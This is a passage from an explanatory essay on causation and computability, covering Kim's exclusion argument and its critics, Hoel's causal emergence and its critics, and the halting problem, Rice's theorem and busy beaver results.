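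Rosenberg writes that "nothing in physical theory will give logically conclusive reasons" to prefer one structure. McKitrick replies that evidence in science is hardly ever logically conclusive, so there could still be evidence for the connections. If there couldn't be, she asks, what reason do we have to believe in them? In *Doubts About Receptivity*, Robinson (2006) questions whether receptivity adds anything. In *Psyche*, an online discussion of the two reviews, Tychic quotes Robinson's comparison with someone who announces that whenever A is north of B, B is south of A. Perhaps "B is open to A's influence" is likewise just another way of saying that A influences B.

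In his dissertation, Rosenberg considered the objection that worlds with the same physics are the same world. He replied that they contain different causal connections, and that anyone who ignores this is no longer a realist about causal structure. This reply will persuade only people who already believe in such connections.

Rosenberg has a better answer in *Causality and the Combination Problem* (2012), which asks us to imagine painting two canvases one drop at a time. The first accepts any colour anywhere, but on the second, each drop limits what can go elsewhere. Next to a drop of green, for example, yellow paint sticks but red bounces off. Rosenberg thinks our world is like the second canvas and that something must make it so. On this view, a theory of causation should explain why one part of the world constrains another at all. Interventionists assume such constraints whenever they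 say that changing X would change Y. Receptive connections would then matter because there would be no constraints without them, even if rearranging them changed no outcome.

Humeans will deny that anything has to make the canvas selective, and Maudlin can say that the laws do. But even if Rosenberg is right that constraint needs connections, this gives us no reason to care whether the charges connect in pairs or in threes. His explanation requires only some structure that produces the pattern, and a world that obeys the laws of physics would have one.

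Rosenberg also describes connections that would change what happens. Suppose the basic laws give each of two atoms a 50% chance of decaying within the hour, and a connection between the atoms ensures that exactly one of them does. Each atom still decays half the time, so studying single atoms would not reveal the connection. Rosenberg says that laws of this kind could be "present, but invisible (or nearly invisible)". The connection would matter causally, because without it both atoms would sometimes decay. But anyone who watched enough pairs would see that exactly one atom always decayed, and would thereby discover strong emergence by the ordinary methods of physics.

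## Whether large-scale causes do work of their own

Suppose there are no laws like the one for Gregg Rosenberg's two atoms, and the laws governing the parts are enough to determine what every whole does. It is still unclear whether large-scale things cause anything. When the valve on a pressure cooker lifts, a cook would say the pressure lifted it. A physicist could instead list the molecules that hit the valve and how hard each one hit. If those impacts were enough to lift the valve, the pressure seems to have contributed nothing further.

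This question affects what builders can conclude from knowing a system's parts. A complete physical description includes every cause if all causes are small-scale, but it might leave some out if pressures, decisions and prices also have effects of their own.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument that large-scale causes have nothing to do. He was writing about the mind, but Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, applies the argument to everything that biologists and economists study. Suppose Maya hears a smoke alarm, decides to leave and stands up. Kim's argument has four premises:

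- *Fixing.* The physical facts fix the large-scale facts. Nobody could be in exactly Maya's physical state without having made her decision.
- *Distinctness.* The decision is not identical with her brain state, because someone in a slightly different brain state could make the same decision.
- *Closure.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Something physical was therefore enough to make Maya stand up, presumably her brain state.
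- *Exclusion.* No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in unusual cases, such as a house that catches fire when two bolts of lightning strike it at once.

Maya's brain state was enough to make her stand up, and her decision was distinct from that brain state. People's standing up does not have two separate causes every time they decide to stand, so Maya's decision did not cause her to stand.

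The same problem arises even if decisions cause only other mental events, such as a feeling of relief. The relief, like the decision, depends on a brain state, and Kim argued that the decision could produce the relief only by producing that brain state, to which the same argument then applies.

As Marras and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, Kim was attacking *nonreductive physicalism*, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being physical themselves. He thought its supporters had to give up either that view or the belief that decisions cause things, but he did not conclude that decisions do nothing.

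### Objections to each premise

One objection to the claim that physical facts fix all causal facts is that some large-scale causes don't seem to consist of any small-scale event. A gardener's failure to water a plant for a week can kill it, but no particular movement of particles makes up the failure. Gallow, in *The Emergence of Causation*, notes that anyone reducing large-scale causes to small-scale ones has to find a small-scale event for every such case. Kim could answer that the complete state of the garden throughout the week fixes the fact that nobody watered the plant. If so, the objection shows only that the relevant physical facts may cover a large region.

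The usual objection to distinctness is that Maya's decision and her brain state might be one event described in two ways, just as one landing can be both the arrival of a flight and the end of a holiday. There would then be only one cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that Kim begs the question against his opponents by inferring, without argument, that two *events* differ because two *properties* do. But even if there is only one event, we can still ask which of its properties mattered. When a heavy red brick breaks a window, only its weight matters. Similarly, the event in Maya's brain may have made her stand up because it was a decision or because of its finer physical details.

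Yates (2024) objects in *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation* that the evidence supports only versions of closure that are too weak for Kim's purpose. The weakest version requires only that a physical effect have a sufficient physical cause. It would be true even if Maya's brain state produced a nonphysical feeling and the two then moved her legs together, because the brain state would still have been enough to start the process. A stronger version requires the basic physical properties of the cause, such as charge and mass, to supply all the power needed for the effect. Even then, large-scale properties lack a causal role only if supplying power is the only causal role a property can have.

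Yates thinks simple physics refutes that addition, because the effect of several forces also depends on how they combine. For example, forces of 3 and 4 newtons on the same object amount to 7 newtons if they point the same way, 5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposed. According to Yates, a full explanation has to mention the higher-level properties that help determine how forces combine. Kim's supporters can reply that these properties come from the arrangement of the particles, which a physical description includes. Premise (3) of the builder's inference also includes the arrangement, so the objection does not threaten it even if Yates is right about closure.

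Rejecting closure may not be enough to escape Kim's conclusion. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out that one of his two versions of the argument does not depend on closure. If the decision caused Maya to stand, and the brain state was enough for the decision, then Kim counts the brain state as a cause of her standing too. Her standing again has two causes, and exclusion allows only one.

Exclusion is the weakest premise, although Kim called it "virtually an analytic truth", meaning roughly that it is true by definition. Suppose a bridge that can carry at most 5 tonnes collapses under a 10-tonne lorry. The lorry's weighing exactly 10 tonnes was sufficient for the collapse, and so was its weighing more than 5. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri explain that philosophers normally call an event *overdetermined* only if its causes are independent, so that either could have occurred without the other. Two bolts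 of lightning are independent in this sense, but the lorry could not have weighed 10 tonnes without weighing more than 5. A brain state that guarantees a decision is not independent of it either. If exclusion makes an exception only for independent causes, the lorry is a counterexample. If it makes an exception for any two sufficient causes, it is trivially true and excludes nothing.

### Proportional causes

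The fact that the lorry weighed more than 5 tonnes and the fact that it weighed exactly 10 were each sufficient for the collapse. The first fits the collapse better, because any weight over 5 tonnes would have broken the bridge. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that causes should be *proportional* to their effects in this way, including everything that mattered and leaving out whatever did not.

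His main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet disc and pecks. The disc's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson one. So the proportional cause is that the disc was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "coloured" is not specific enough. Similarly, Maya would still have stood up if one of her neurons had fired a thousandth of a second later, so her decision seems to fit the effect better than her exact brain state does.

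Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this idea into a test. On their account, a cause *makes a difference* to an effect if two things are true. When the cause occurs, in the actual situation and others very like it, the effect occurs. If the cause had not occurred, the effect would not have occurred either. Their example is someone who waves for a taxi:

| Possible cause | When it occurs, does she wave for a taxi? | Without it, would she have failed to? | Makes a difference? |
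|---|---|---|---|
| Her exact brain state | Yes | No, a slightly different state would have done | No |
| Her intention to wave for a taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her intention to wave at something | No, she might wave at a friend | Yes | No |

On this test, the large-scale cause excludes the small-scale one, the reverse of Kim's conclusion. List and Menzies infer that closure is false if "cause" means something that makes a difference, because some physical effects then have no small-scale cause.

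Jäger objects that the test gives different answers in cases that seem alike. Suppose an experimenter draws at random from a box that holds one crimson disc and one blue disc. She draws the crimson disc and the pigeon pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. So the disc's being crimson passes the test, but only because there was no scarlet disc in the box.

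Jäger's remedy is to ask what would have happened if the disc had been red *without* being crimson. The pigeon would still have pecked, so being crimson was not required. But the same question can also rule out red. Suppose the pigeon always pecks at worms. If the disc had the property of being red or having a worm attached, but was not red, it would have a worm attached and the pigeon would peck, so being red was not required either. Jäger therefore excludes arbitrary combinations like "red or wormy", so he needs some account of which combinations are arbitrary. His revised test keeps Kim's exclusion principle, but the large-scale property still counts as the cause in many cases.

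Kim and his critics are partly talking about different things. Maya's exact brain state can be sufficient for her standing up even if a slightly different one would also have made her stand. Someone can use either fact to predict what she will do, but to keep her in her seat they need to know that changing her mind will work and changing one neuron's timing won't.

### Whether large-scale explanations are better

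James Woodward, who developed interventionism, used proportionality to argue that large-scale explanations are sometimes better than small-scale ones. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that it does not favour them. Interventionists allow almost anything that can take two or more values to count as a variable. Woodward's version of proportionality requires each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. Franklin-Hall compares three variables for the pigeon:

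1. The disc is scarlet, or it is cyan.
2. The disc is red, or it is some other colour.
3. The pigeon sees a red disc, gets food, feels a tickle on its chin or receives an electrical stimulus to its cerebellum, or else none of these happens.

The variable whose values are scarlet and cyan meets Woodward's requirement. Changing the disc from scarlet to cyan would stop the pigeon from pecking, and changing it back would make the pigeon peck again. So the requirement gives no reason to prefer the variable that has red as a value.

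One might reply that the variable with scarlet and cyan leaves out too many possibilities, such as crimson and green. But if the best variable is the one that covers the most possibilities, the long list beats red, since any item on it would make the pigeon peck. By this standard, an ecologist should not explain a shortage of rabbits by saying that the number of foxes rose. She should say that the number of foxes rose, or there was a flood, or hunters came, or an influenza broke out, or an earthquake buried the warrens, which no ecologist would accept as an explanation.

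Franklin-Hall also considers requiring *stability*, meaning that the relationship should hold in many background conditions. Red discs make the pigeon peck only if there is enough light, whereas the long list also needs the right conditions for food, tickling and electricity, so red looks more stable. But writing these conditions into the list ("a red disc in good light, or food in moving air, and so on") makes it as stable as a law of physics. She concludes that interventionists need a further limit on variables. This limit might come from metaphysics, if some properties are more natural than others, or from human purposes, if we prefer variables we can control.

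This is a strong objection to the idea that causal facts alone determine the best level of explanation. It does not make the causal facts uncertain, since people who disagree about whether to mention scarlet or red can agree completely about which discs would make the pigeon peck.

### Sober on pegs and cigarettes

Other philosophers argued from multiple realisation that physics cannot properly explain large-scale events. Hilary Putnam gave the example of a board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of every particle in the peg and the board would be either a terrible explanation or none. The particles could have been different in countless ways without changing the result.

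Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. It would be a mistake to say that a peg fits a square hole because it is green, since the colour has no effect on whether it fits. The peg's particles do affect whether it fits, even if most people would not want an explanation that lists them all.

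Small-scale details can also be what people most want to know. Sober imagines that every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens. To put numbers on his example, suppose that smokers exposed to carcinogen A have a 20% chance of lung cancer and those exposed to carcinogen B have a 5% chance. If a third of smokers get A and the rest get B, the overall chance is

(1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 10%.

The 10% figure is true of smokers in general, and it would change if manufacturers switched ingredients. A smoker who learns that her brand contains A learns that her own risk is twice as high. Sober concludes that large-scale explanations have more breadth and small-scale ones more depth, and that the choice between them is a matter of taste.

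He adds that the physical facts have a kind of completeness that large-scale facts lack. If the present physical facts fix the present large-scale facts, then

P(later event | physical facts and large-scale facts now) = P(later event | physical facts now).

For example, someone who already knows which carcinogen a smoker inhales, how much, and everything else about her body can't better predict whether she will get cancer by learning that she smokes. But someone who knows only that she smokes can usually improve the prediction by finding out which carcinogen she inhales. Philosophers who argue from multiple realisation generally accept fixing, so Sober thinks they are committed to this completeness as well.

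### A distant planet and stagflation

Sober's result concerns all the physical facts. Gallow argues that it would be a mistake to infer that large-scale causes are just small-scale causes added together. His example involves one orbit of Gliese 163c, a planet about 49 light years away, and the stagflation of the 1970s, a combination of high inflation and a stagnant economy. The orbit began in 1900. Moving any particle in the planet slightly during that orbit would have changed its gravitational pull on every particle on Earth once the influence had time to arrive. The particles that made up the economy of the 1970s would then have followed very slightly different paths. So the exact movements of the planet's particles were among the causes of the exact movements of the particles in the economy.

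But the planet's orbit did not cause stagflation. So Gallow argues that causation between two large-scale events cannot simply consist of causation between the particle movements that make them up. If it did, nearly everything that happened early enough would have caused nearly everything later. He defends the claim about particles on all the main theories of causation, including interventionism.

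Gallow says that no price would have been different without the orbit. That is not obvious, since tiny differences can grow in chaotic systems such as the weather, and a bad harvest can raise prices. His other example, in which the moon wanes while a window shatters, avoids this problem. The moon's particles affect the exact path of every piece of glass, but the window would have shattered whatever the moon was doing.

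David Lewis thought that such remote influences are genuine causes, but so small that people ignore them. Gallow answers with a case in which the larger influence is not the cause. Sabeen puts a deadly poison in Stephanie's drink. You cannot stop her, so you add an anaesthetic to spare Stephanie pain. Without the anaesthetic, Stephanie would have died in agony. Without the poison, the anaesthetic would have killed her shortly afterwards, and her last moments would have looked much the same. The anaesthetic therefore had the larger influence on how she died, but the poison killed her. Gallow admits that his opponents could offer further explanations of why we say this, but he thinks it simpler to accept that it is true.

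Gallow calls his view *causal emergentism*, but it is much weaker than strong emergence. It requires no new laws, and he accepts that the physical facts may fix every large-scale causal fact. Kim had written as if large-scale causation must be either basic or reducible to small-scale causation. Gallow thinks it could instead reduce to small-scale facts without reducing to small-scale *causal* facts.

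Suppose, for example, that a committee motion needs five of nine votes and passes by seven to two. Each vote affected the tally, since changing it would have changed the count, but no single vote affected whether the motion passed. If the motion had instead passed by five to four, each vote would still have affected the tally, and each of the five votes in favour would also have been necessary for the motion to pass. A list of which votes affected the tally is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which votes affected the outcome. To find that out, we need to know how everyone voted and how many votes the motion needed, and then work out whether changing each vote would have changed the outcome.

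A complete physical description includes the laws as well as the states of the particles, so it can fix what would happen to prices, windows and motions in other circumstances. Large-scale causes therefore need no extra force or ingredient. But someone who only traces which particles influence which will find that almost everything influences almost everything else, and she still has to work out which differences would change the large-scale result.

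### Hoel's effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much causal work happens at each scale. He and his colleagues proposed in 2013 that a large-scale description can be more informative about causes than a complete small-scale one, which he calls *causal emergence*. Hoel (2016) developed the idea in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*. His measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits that a system's present state gives about its next state if we put the system into each of its possible states equally often.

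For example, suppose a cat lives in a house with four rooms. It wanders at random when it is on the ground floor, but if it is in the attic, it stays there because the door is shut.

```
room now      room an hour later
kitchen       kitchen, hall or lounge (1/3 each)
hall          kitchen, hall or lounge (1/3 each)
lounge        kitchen, hall or lounge (1/3 each)
attic         attic (certain)
```

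If we put the cat in each room equally often, it is equally likely to be in any of the four an hour later. Before we learn where it started, our uncertainty about where it ends up is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If we learn that it started on the ground floor, three rooms are still equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If we learn that it started in the attic, there is no uncertainty. Since the cat starts on the ground floor three times out of four, the average uncertainty once we know the starting room is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits. The effective information is 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

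Now suppose we record only the floor. There are two states, and the cat always stays on the floor where it started. If we put it on each floor equally often, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about which floor it will end up on, and learning the starting floor removes all of it. The effective information is 1 bit, so the less detailed description gets the higher score.

Hoel compares this to error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise. The cat's wandering is like that noise. It changes which room the cat is in but never which floor, so the floor predicts what happens next more reliably.

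### Criticisms of uniform interventions

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain comes from comparing two different experiments. If we put the cat in each room equally often, it starts in the attic a quarter of the time. If we put it on each floor equally often, it starts in the attic half the time. Here are the scores when we use the same experiment for both descriptions:

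| How often the cat starts in the attic | Bits from knowing the room | Bits from knowing the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 |

Hoel's comparison takes 0.81 from the top row and 1 from the bottom row, but within either row the larger scale has no advantage. Aaronson adds that it never could, because the small-scale state determines the large-scale state. His example has eight states and no randomness. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The small scale scores 0.54 bits, and grouping the first seven states raises the score to 1 bit, but the two scales score the same if we use the same experiment for both.

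In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he defends treating the states at each scale equally. Otherwise, he argues, scientists who wanted to know how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to consider how many atoms each contains. This is reasonable for switches, since the user chooses between on and off, not between arrangements of atoms. But it does not answer Aaronson's main objection, because the larger scale may be a better way to control something without containing any information that the smaller scale lacks.

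Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise a different problem. Hoel defines an intervention on a large-scale state as an equally weighted average over all the small-scale states that belong to it. This is harmless for the cat, because all three ground-floor rooms lead to the same places with the same probabilities. But Hoel's method can also group states that have different effects. In one of his own examples, seven of eight states lead to noticeably different places, and grouping them still raises the score from 0.81 bits to 1.

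Eberhardt and Lee compare this to total cholesterol. If one type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, nobody can predict the effect of raising the total without knowing which type went up. Giving each type equal weight produces a prediction, but it need not match the effect of any treatment a doctor gives. Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat to 80°F produces one arrangement of air molecules, probably close to the one already there, rather than an average of every possible arrangement with that temperature, including very strange ones. They also show that the result can depend on whether one groups the states before or after leaving a variable out of the model.

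### What changed in 2025

Hoel now scores each scale by how certain its effects are given their causes, and how few causes share an effect. With his preferred formulas, the score is the effective information divided by the largest number of bits possible at that scale. In the cat example, the rooms score 0.81/2, or 0.41, and the floors score 1/1, or 1.

The old version could miss cases where grouping removes randomness. For example, a cat in a house with two floors of four rooms each might wander at random but never leave the floor it starts on. The room-level and floor-level descriptions both carry 1 bit, so the old version found no causal emergence. The new version gives the room-level description a score of 1/3 and the floor-level description a score of 1.

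The old version also picked a single best scale, whereas the new one gives each scale a share of the score. In the four-room house, the separate rooms contribute 0.41. Combining the kitchen and the hall adds 0.17, and including the lounge in that group adds another 0.42, for a total of 1. Hoel regards this as a better answer to Kim, because large-scale causes add to small-scale ones without replacing them.

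He also argues that the new version does not depend on uniform interventions. This is true of the cat, because if it starts in the attic a quarter of the time in both descriptions, the floors still score higher than the rooms, at 0.81 against 0.41. But both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, and the floors score higher only because we divide their bits by 1 and the rooms' by 2. The new score therefore measures how efficiently a description captures what happens next, and doesn't show that the floors have an influence the rooms lack.

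The gain disappears if every small-scale state has one certain successor that it shares with no other state. Suppose the cat always goes from the kitchen to the hall, from the hall to the lounge and from the lounge back to the kitchen, while a cat in the attic still stays there. The rooms then score 1, the highest possible score, so grouping them cannot add anything. In Aaronson's example, all eight states have certain successors, but grouping still produces a gain because seven of them share the same one.

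If each complete state of the universe leads to exactly one later state and comes from exactly one earlier state, a complete physical description would show no causal emergence. Hoel accepts this but answers that nobody could intervene on the whole universe from outside, so the idea of causation would not apply to it. Scientists' models cover only part of the world and nearly always contain some uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the measure as a tool for choosing models. But if the uncertainty comes only from what a model leaves out, the advantage of the larger scale comes from our ignorance of the details. Genuine chance in the laws could give the larger scale an advantage that more knowledge would not remove.

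Even then, the large-scale score would come from small-scale probabilities. We calculate how the cat moves between floors by averaging and adding the probabilities of its moves between rooms. Anyone with the table of rooms can therefore work out both scores, and two houses with the same table must have the same scores. So causal emergence in Hoel's sense is compatible with the physical facts fixing everything.

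It can still be hard to find the right grouping. There are 15 ways to group four states, including leaving them all separate, but 115,975 ways to group ten. Hoel admits that checking every grouping is not feasible for larger systems, and suggests shortcuts. A device with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, so its builder could know exactly how each state leads to the next and still never find the description that makes its behaviour easy to predict.

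## What no general method can decide about a program

The builder of a device with ten switches can predict what it will do by tracing all 1,024 states. A program with unlimited memory has no such fixed number of states. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every such program, even whether it will ever finish. The program's text and input still fix everything it does, so his result limits only what people can work out about it.

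### A program that does the opposite

A program *halts* if it eventually stops. For example, a program that counts to ten halts, but one that counts forever does not. Since a program is text, it can be the input to another program, or even to itself.

Suppose someone has written a perfect predictor. Given any program and any input, it always gives the correct answer, in a finite time, about whether the program will halt on that input. We can then use it to write a program called Contrary, which works like this:

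1. Take the text of a program.
2. Ask the predictor whether that program halts when its input is its own text.
3. If the predictor answers "it halts", loop forever. If it answers "it runs forever", stop.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if the predictor's output is "halts", and it halts if the output is "runs forever". The predictor is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

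If the predictor is imperfect but always gives some answer, anyone who knows its answer about Contrary can work out what Contrary will do, and a second predictor might get Contrary right. But someone could write another contrary program for the second predictor. Turing proved that no single program is right about *every* program. As Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, any single question does have a program that answers it correctly, because a program can simply print the answer. If the question is whether one particular program halts, either "print yes" or "print no" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which. A class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly.

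If a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or run forever, so waiting alone cannot show that a program never halts.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every property of the functions that programs compute. A program's function gives an output for each input on which the program halts and no output for any other input. Rice's theorem states that if some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

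To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program returns 0 when given 5. To find out whether some program T halts, we could write a new program that runs T, ignores the result and then returns 0. If T halts, the new program returns 0 when given 5. If T runs forever, the new program never returns anything. The checker would let us determine whether T halts, and no checker can do that for every T. The same method works for any other property that a program lacks if it never returns anything. If a program that never returns anything has the property, we can test for the opposite property instead.

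The theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function must both have the property or both lack it. The table gives examples, including one about passwords from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016).

| Question about a program | Is it about the function? | Can one method always answer it? |
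|---|---|---|
| Does it return 0 when given 5? | Yes | No |
| Does it accept exactly one password? | Yes | No |
| Is its text longer than 1,000 characters? | No | Yes, by counting |
| Given 5, does it halt within 1,000 steps? | No | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it ever reach its last line? | No | No, but this needs a separate proof |

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the question of whether an AI ever reaches a certain internal state as one example of Rice's theorem. But two programs can compute the same function through different internal states, so this question, like the one about the last line, is undecidable in general because of Turing's result rather than Rice's.

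Neither theorem rules out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". For example, the Linux operating system lets people load small programs into its core, but only if an automatic checker can establish that they will finish and stay within their own memory. The checker rejects some harmless programs because it cannot tell that they are harmless.

### Five states and 47,176,870 steps

Short programs can be hard to predict. Turing's model of a computer, the *Turing machine*, has an endless tape of cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. A table specifies what the machine does next, depending on its current state and the symbol it reads. The five-state machine below starts in state A on a tape that contains only 0s.

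| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

In its first four steps the machine writes four 1s in a row, and in the next three it goes back and erases two of them. It halts at step 47,176,870, when it reads a 0 in state E for the first time.

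Tibor Radó asked in 1962 how long a machine with *n* states can run on an empty tape if it eventually halts. The longest possible run, S(*n*), is one version of the *busy beaver* function. No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could run any *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps, and if it was still running, it would never halt. That would solve the halting problem for machines that start on an empty tape, which is also undecidable.

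But people can still find particular values. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but in 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) is 107. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine above in 1989, and Brady predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that it holds the record. An online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof.

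There are about 16.7 trillion tables with five states. Many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses, and without these duplicates there are 181,385,789. For each of these machines, the group had to show either that it halts within 47,176,870 steps or that it never halts. To prove that a machine never halts, they usually looked for a description that fits the starting position, still fits after any further step, and never fits a machine that is about to halt. For instance, if a machine in state A that reads a 0 writes 0, moves right and stays in A, "in state A with only 0s ahead" is such a description.

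No single method of this kind worked for every machine. The group wrote many, each for a large family of machines, and 13 machines each needed their own proof. One of the 13 settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than 10²⁵ times the age of the universe, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine. The proof checker Coq verified the whole argument.

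### The six-state case

S(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines remained unsolved on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. There had been 964 in early September. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers. A six-state machine found in June 2025 eventually halts, but only after more steps than a tower of powers (10 to the 10 to the 10, and so on) with more than eleven million 10s. Its discoverer then found another that runs far longer.

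One of the unsolved machines, Antihydra, amounts to a short problem in arithmetic. Start with 8. If a number *x* is even, the next is 3*x*/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3*x* − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to come up about equally often, which would make halting extremely unlikely. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance at about 1 in 10 to the power 224 million. So people can be very confident that Antihydra will run forever, even though nobody has proved it.

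Hard cases are sometimes solved. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis two months later with Anthropic's AI model Claude. We therefore know that Shunia's machine never halts.

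For some machines, though, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether the machine halts. One machine with 215 states searches through every proof from the ZF axioms, the standard basis for mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* dates the machine to 21 October 2026 and traces the record for the fewest states back to a 7,910-state machine from 2016.

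Turing's result implies that some machines run forever but cannot be proved to do so from the axioms. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* proves this in a few lines. Suppose that every machine that runs forever could be proved to do so from the axioms. We could then run any machine while searching for such a proof, and eventually the machine would halt or we would find the proof. This would be a general method for solving the halting problem, which Turing showed cannot exist.

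### Undecidable questions in physics

A physical system also has undecidable questions if it can imitate any Turing machine. The Game of Life can, because streams of gliders can carry signals and do logic, as Conway and his colleagues showed. So no general method can tell whether a given pattern will ever die out. This result requires an unlimited grid, and results about more realistic physics also depend on something infinite.

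In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed how a single moving particle could imitate a Turing machine. A point in a square represents the whole tape. The binary digits of one coordinate list the symbols to the left of the head, and the digits of the other list the symbols to the right. When the head moves, one number gains a digit at the front and the other loses one, so one coordinate roughly halves and the other roughly doubles. A simple rule for stretching, squeezing and rearranging parts of the square can therefore carry out each step of the machine. Moore argued that a particle moving under suitable forces in three dimensions could follow such a rule. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region then depends on whether the machine halts. This is worse than ordinary chaos, because no general method can predict whether the particle will enter the region, even if its starting point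 is known exactly.

This proof needs infinite precision. If the square is a metre wide, changing the symbol in the fiftieth cell from the head moves the point by less than the width of a proton. No real particle has a position definite enough to store a long tape this way. Real systems are also noisy, and in 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas showed that even a little noise can make a system's long-run statistics computable again.

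Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas used Moore's method in 2021 to construct a fluid flow that can imitate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a drop starting at a given point will ever reach a given region. Their proof also needs infinite precision, since the starting point encodes the tape. The fluid has no viscosity and no molecules, and it flows through a curved space whose geometry they designed for the purpose.

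Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide which materials in a certain family have a *spectral gap*. A material's spectral gap is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest energy state to the next one, and it affects properties such as how the material conducts electricity. The materials in the family are imaginary, and each is a flat grid of atoms in which only neighbours interact. Whether one of them has a gap depends on whether a certain Turing machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

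The idealisation here is infinite size. A computer could in principle calculate the energies of any finite piece and find the gap, but the result for a small piece may not show what a larger one will do. A material in this family could appear to have no gap at every size anyone had tried, then turn out to have one at a larger size. That should worry anyone who relies on small samples, although the materials in the proof are far more contrived than anything in a laboratory.

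*Computational Theory of Biological Function I* (Maimon, 2018) applies a similar argument to living cells. Because proteins store and process information, Maimon treats a cell as a general-purpose computer and concludes that no method can predict the behaviour of biological systems in general. Such a computer needs both memory and complex behaviour. The air lacks lasting memory because it loses any pattern we impose on it within months. The moons of Jupiter could store information in their orbits forever, but they move too regularly to run an arbitrary program. Maimon assumes that a cell has "an effectively infinite memory capacity", but a real cell has a finite number of molecules.

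### One kilobyte of memory

Halting is decidable for real computers, which have finite memory, if they receive no further input and nothing in them happens by chance. Such a computer has a finite number of states, so it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. We can find out which by running two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other. If the fast copy halts, the program halts, and if the two copies are in the same state again before then, the program is in a loop.

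But this can take impossibly long. A device with one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. In the worst case, the two copies would have to run for roughly that many steps. Melo and colleagues say that checking any finite computer requires a much larger one. But checking for halting takes only modest extra memory, and the main obstacle is time.

Contrary programs can also defeat a predictor on a finite computer if the predictor has a deadline. Suppose a predictor takes at most an hour to predict whether a program will halt within two hours. A program on an equally fast computer can run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what was predicted. The predictor can avoid this only if it is allowed more time than the programs it is predicting.

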